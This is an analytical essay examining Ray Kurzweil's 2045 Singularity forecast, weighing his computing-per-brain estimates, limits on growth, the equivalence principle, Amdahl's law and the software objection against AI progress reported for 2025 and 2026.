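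Kurzweil answers in the book that equal capacity "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He doesn't say how large an expansion would be profound, and earlier in the same chapter he describes the Singularity as an expansion "by a factor of trillions". The 2045 date depends on the round figure of a billion, which he never derives. At the growth rate his forecast requires between the early 2030s and 2045, a thousandfold threshold would put the Singularity in about 2036 and a millionfold threshold in about 2041.

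AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil compares brains with a year's production of machines when he should use all the machines running at once. This matters little, since about two thirds of the AI capacity in existence at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. The gap would widen if growth slowed. If spending stayed level, computing per dollar rose 49 percent a year and owners kept their chips running, the stock would settle at about three times annual production. That is still a small correction compared with the factor of 100,000 by which the brain estimates differ.

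### Whether the growth can last

The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth processes follow S-curves. They look exponential at first, then slow as they approach a ceiling, and nobody can distinguish an S-curve from an exponential by the early part alone. Paul Davies, also a physicist, similarly argued in a 2006 *Nature* review of Kurzweil's book that exponential growth never lasts.

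Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually stops, and compares it to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they reach the limits of their environment. But he argues that computing has already passed through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and that each time one reached its limits, another replaced it. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits built from molecules. By his estimate, a one-inch cube of carbon-nanotube circuitry would provide 10^24 cps, so a hundred cubes would match the combined computing power of all human brains. He thinks physics ultimately allows about 10^42 cps in a kilogram of matter without much heat. In 2024 he told Science Friday that computing was still "very, very far" from its limit.

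This answers the claim that physics forbids 10^35 cps, but it doesn't show that anyone will be able to buy such machines by 2045, because physical limits are little help in predicting chip prices. The chips behind the AI boom are still made of silicon, twenty years after Kurzweil described its successor.

Electricity is a nearer constraint. The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A thousand times as much computing at the same efficiency would need tens of terawatts, but all the world's power stations generate roughly 3.5 terawatts on average. Chips would have to become at least several times more efficient before 10^26 was possible on today's grid. Kurzweil expects them to, since the energy used per calculation has also been falling exponentially. He adds that the Earth receives 10,000 times as much energy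 from sunlight as humans need.

Money may run short first. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by five of the largest data-centre builders would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. It thinks computing can keep growing as fast as it has at the leading AI companies only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Kurzweil believes it will, but someone who doubts this has good reason to expect growth to slow well before computing reaches 10^35.

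### The millionfold of 2024

Kurzweil still dates the Singularity to 2045, but in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* he now expects people to "expand our intelligence a millionfold" by then, through tiny devices in the brain that link it to artificial neurons in data centres. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he describes people augmenting themselves with millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

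The billion and the million are not directly comparable, because the old forecast compared the machines built in one year with all human brains, while the new one compares an enhanced person with the same person unaided. Giving 10 billion people a millionfold increase would take 10^32 cps at 10^16 per brain, or 10^30 at 10^14, so the new forecast needs between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the old one's hardware. Even the lower figure is far more than the 4 × 10^26 cps or so that a trillion dollars' worth of chips would supply in 2045 at the recent rate of price improvement.

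## Whether calculations per second measure intelligence

Kurzweil forecasts that the machines built in one year in the mid-2040s will perform a billion times as many calculations per second (cps) as all human brains. He calls them "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence", which is a claim about ability. He gives three reasons why machines would use their speed at least as well as people do: they run at peak capacity, while humanity's 10^26 cps is "poorly utilized"; they remember accurately; and they share skills.

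The ability of computers to share what they learn is the best of the three reasons. One of Kurzweil's companies spent years teaching a computer to recognise continuous speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Anyone could then copy the finished skill to another computer in seconds, whereas a person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to a friend's brain.

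The estimate's use of peak capacity matters less. A 40-hour week is about a quarter of all hours, so if four people in ten have jobs, people work about a tenth of the time on average. Correcting for that raises the forecast from nine orders of magnitude to ten.

All three advantages depend on the machine already having human abilities. Kurzweil accepts this. He calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and says that even the computing capacity of whole nations won't automatically produce human-level ability.

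The phrase "a billion times more powerful" is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, where each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A ratio such as "a billion times" also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Calculations per second do have a true zero, so "a billion times the speed" is meaningful, but nobody has shown that "a billion times the intelligence" is.

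### The equivalence principle

Kurzweil's equivalence principle is that an object should be rated by the simplest method that gives the same result. He therefore rates a falling stone at perhaps 1 cps, however active its atoms are, because the only result is how long the fall takes.

The rule is sensible, but it makes every rating depend on the best program written so far. Kurzweil reports that between 1945 and 1985, better methods cut the operations needed to solve one type of equation by a factor of 300,000. A computer running the 1945 method at 10^16 cps does work that the 1985 method can do at about 3 × 10^10 cps, so the rule lowers the computer's rating to that figure, although the machine is the same. In chess, the program Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers in 2002, played as well as Deep Blue had in 1997, so Deep Blue's rating fell too.

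Humanity's total can change in the same way. If someone wrote a program that did everything a brain does at 10^13 cps, humanity's rating would fall from 10^26 to 10^23 without anyone becoming less intelligent. The principle gives no figure for abilities that no program reproduces, because the brain is the only known method.

The rating also depends on the task. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes several minutes to do around 200 simple steps. That is less than one step a second, which is about the same rating as the falling stone's.

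The billionfold lead of the machines of 2045 also depends on a guess about software. With the same hardware, the lead shrinks to a millionfold if the best software needs 10^19 cps to do one person's thinking, and grows to a hundred billionfold if the software needs 10^14.

### Adding brains together

Multiplying one brain's speed by 10 billion gives the combined speed of 10 billion separate computers. That total would describe a single machine only if the brains could exchange information quickly, and they can't. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Kurzweil puts a person's working store of knowledge at 10^13 bits, which would take more than 8,000 years to recite at that rate. A data-centre link carrying a trillion bits a second could move the same amount in ten seconds.

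In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. By Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 cps per brain, his opponents had a combined computing power of at least 5 × 10^20 cps. Kasparov won, but the game was hard because strong players on the other side analysed positions and argued for particular moves, and the crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone. The improvement came from how they organised themselves, which a total in cps doesn't measure.

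Brains also duplicate much of each other's work. If a million pupils work out the same sum, the equivalence principle would count the work once, because calculating the answer once and sharing it takes the least computation. For many purposes this counts too little, since each pupil needs to learn arithmetic and everyone needs their own brain to cross a road. But such repetition adds little to the discovery of anything new.

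A person living ten thousand years ago had roughly the same brain as a person today, and so roughly the same calculations per second (cps). Yet what people can achieve has grown enormously since then, even per head, because they now have writing, schools, specialised trades and institutions that outlive their members. Machines can inherit much of this, which helps Kurzweil's case for powerful AI but weakens his case for measuring it in cps.

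Some work divides easily among many minds. A thousand people can translate a thousand separate letters, or test a thousand chemicals, in about the time one person needs for one. A mathematical proof is harder to split, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, of which 10 days' work must happen in order and 90 days' work can be shared out:

| Who does the work | Work done in order | Work shared out | Total |
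|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 10 days | 90 days | 100 days |
| 10 people | 10 days | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1,000 people | 10 days | about 2 hours | just over 10 days |
| 10 billion people | 10 days | almost nothing | 10 days |
| 1 worker, 1,000 times as fast | about 14 minutes | about 2 hours | about 2.4 hours |

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a group can finish a task than one worker. If a fraction s of the work must happen in order, N workers finish it 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one, so the gain can never exceed 1/s. When a tenth of the work must happen in order, even a thousand people can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one person. A single worker a thousand times as fast as one person has the same calculations per second (cps) as the thousand people combined, but finishes about a hundred times as fast as they do.

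A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought up Amdahl's law and asked how far computing power can substitute for other things. The question matters for a passage the review quotes from the book, in which Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. His figure follows (a million hours is about 114 years) only if intelligence multiplies progress just as speed does and no step has to wait for the outside world. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the scientists think, unless a simulation can replace it.

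### The software objection

Many critics accepted Kurzweil's hardware forecast, or at least did not strongly object to it, but asked where the software would come from. The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2008 that sheer processing power was not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had accused Kurzweil of relying on a "deus ex machina" to supply the software.

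Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software and thought all of them unlikely by 2045: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Their main reason was that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. They called this the complexity brake, in a passage quoted by Kling in *The Complexity Brake*. Progress therefore gets harder over time, and even a good scan of a brain is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how its parts behave.

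In *The Singularity Is Far* (2011), the neuroscientist David Linden accepted that data about the brain were growing exponentially but thought understanding was growing only linearly. His criticism is fair, because much of Kurzweil's evidence concerns scanner resolution and database size, both of which he says double about every year. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converts this progress into years to compare it with the hardware schedule, so he hasn't shown that the software would be ready in time.

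Kurzweil (2011), replying to Allen in *Kurzweil responds*, said he had written his book to answer criticisms such as the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example answers the charge that software stands still, but it is awkward for anyone who measures progress in calculations per second, because the larger factor came from algorithms.

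Kurzweil argues in the book that the brain can't be as intricate as it looks, because its design comes from a genome that compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The genome contains rules for growing the brain, and growth repeats the same patterns many times. This argument makes it plausible that a fairly short program could produce a brain-like learner. But another commenter on the LessWrong review observed that we can't tell from it how hard the program would be to write or how much computing power it would need.

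Kurzweil's "specific game plan" was to reverse engineer the brain. He expected detailed models and simulations of its several hundred regions within twenty years, or by about 2025. Neuroscientists didn't meet that deadline. But he had also said in *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, published by Edge, that reverse engineering was not the only route to AI with the full range of human abilities.

### What AI did in 2025 and 2026

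Engineers have instead judged AI systems by the problems they solve and the tasks they complete. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that public models complete half of its tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software work.

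These models are artificial neural networks, not brain emulations, and their units only loosely resemble neurons. The models learn from human writing and then from practice on problems. Allen and Greaves had doubted that anyone would build such abilities from scratch by 2045. Their complexity brake applies to understanding, and training largely avoids it because engineers can produce a capable network without knowing in detail how it works. Kurzweil was more accurate in expecting machines to learn by adjusting themselves instead of following rules written by people, but he was wrong about where the methods would mostly come from.

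Kurzweil was also wrong about how much gains in software efficiency would matter. His book says its forecasts "do not rely on ongoing progress in software efficiency", because hardware would keep improving anyway. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the strongest models could still have used more.

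By Kurzweil's main figure for one brain, a training run of 10^26 operations equals the computation of about ten people's brains over their first thirty years. This comparison makes the machine look more efficient than it is, because the machine learns from what billions of people wrote and the count excludes the experiments before the final run. Even so, the total is far below the combined computation of all human brains. The world's AI chips together still have only about a thousandth of the 10^26 calculations per second that Kurzweil estimated for all human brains, so AI did not need to match them before it could prove major theorems.

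Based on the Claude figures, McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 training operations could miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends lowering it to 10^25. Regulators who use operations as a measure of capability have much the same difficulty as Kurzweil, because better algorithms keep increasing the capability that a given number of operations can produce.

Hardware still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Many of those algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Crediting the whole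 fourfold gain to the algorithm would overlook the computing power it required.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast as before. Lewis's warning about scales also applies to that index, so "twice as fast" is only a rough description. The acceleration roughly coincided with the spread of models that reason at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Both are new methods of turning extra computation into better answers. Kurzweil was right that more computing power would bring more capable machines, but he treated the relationship between the two as fixed in his forecast, and it has kept changing.
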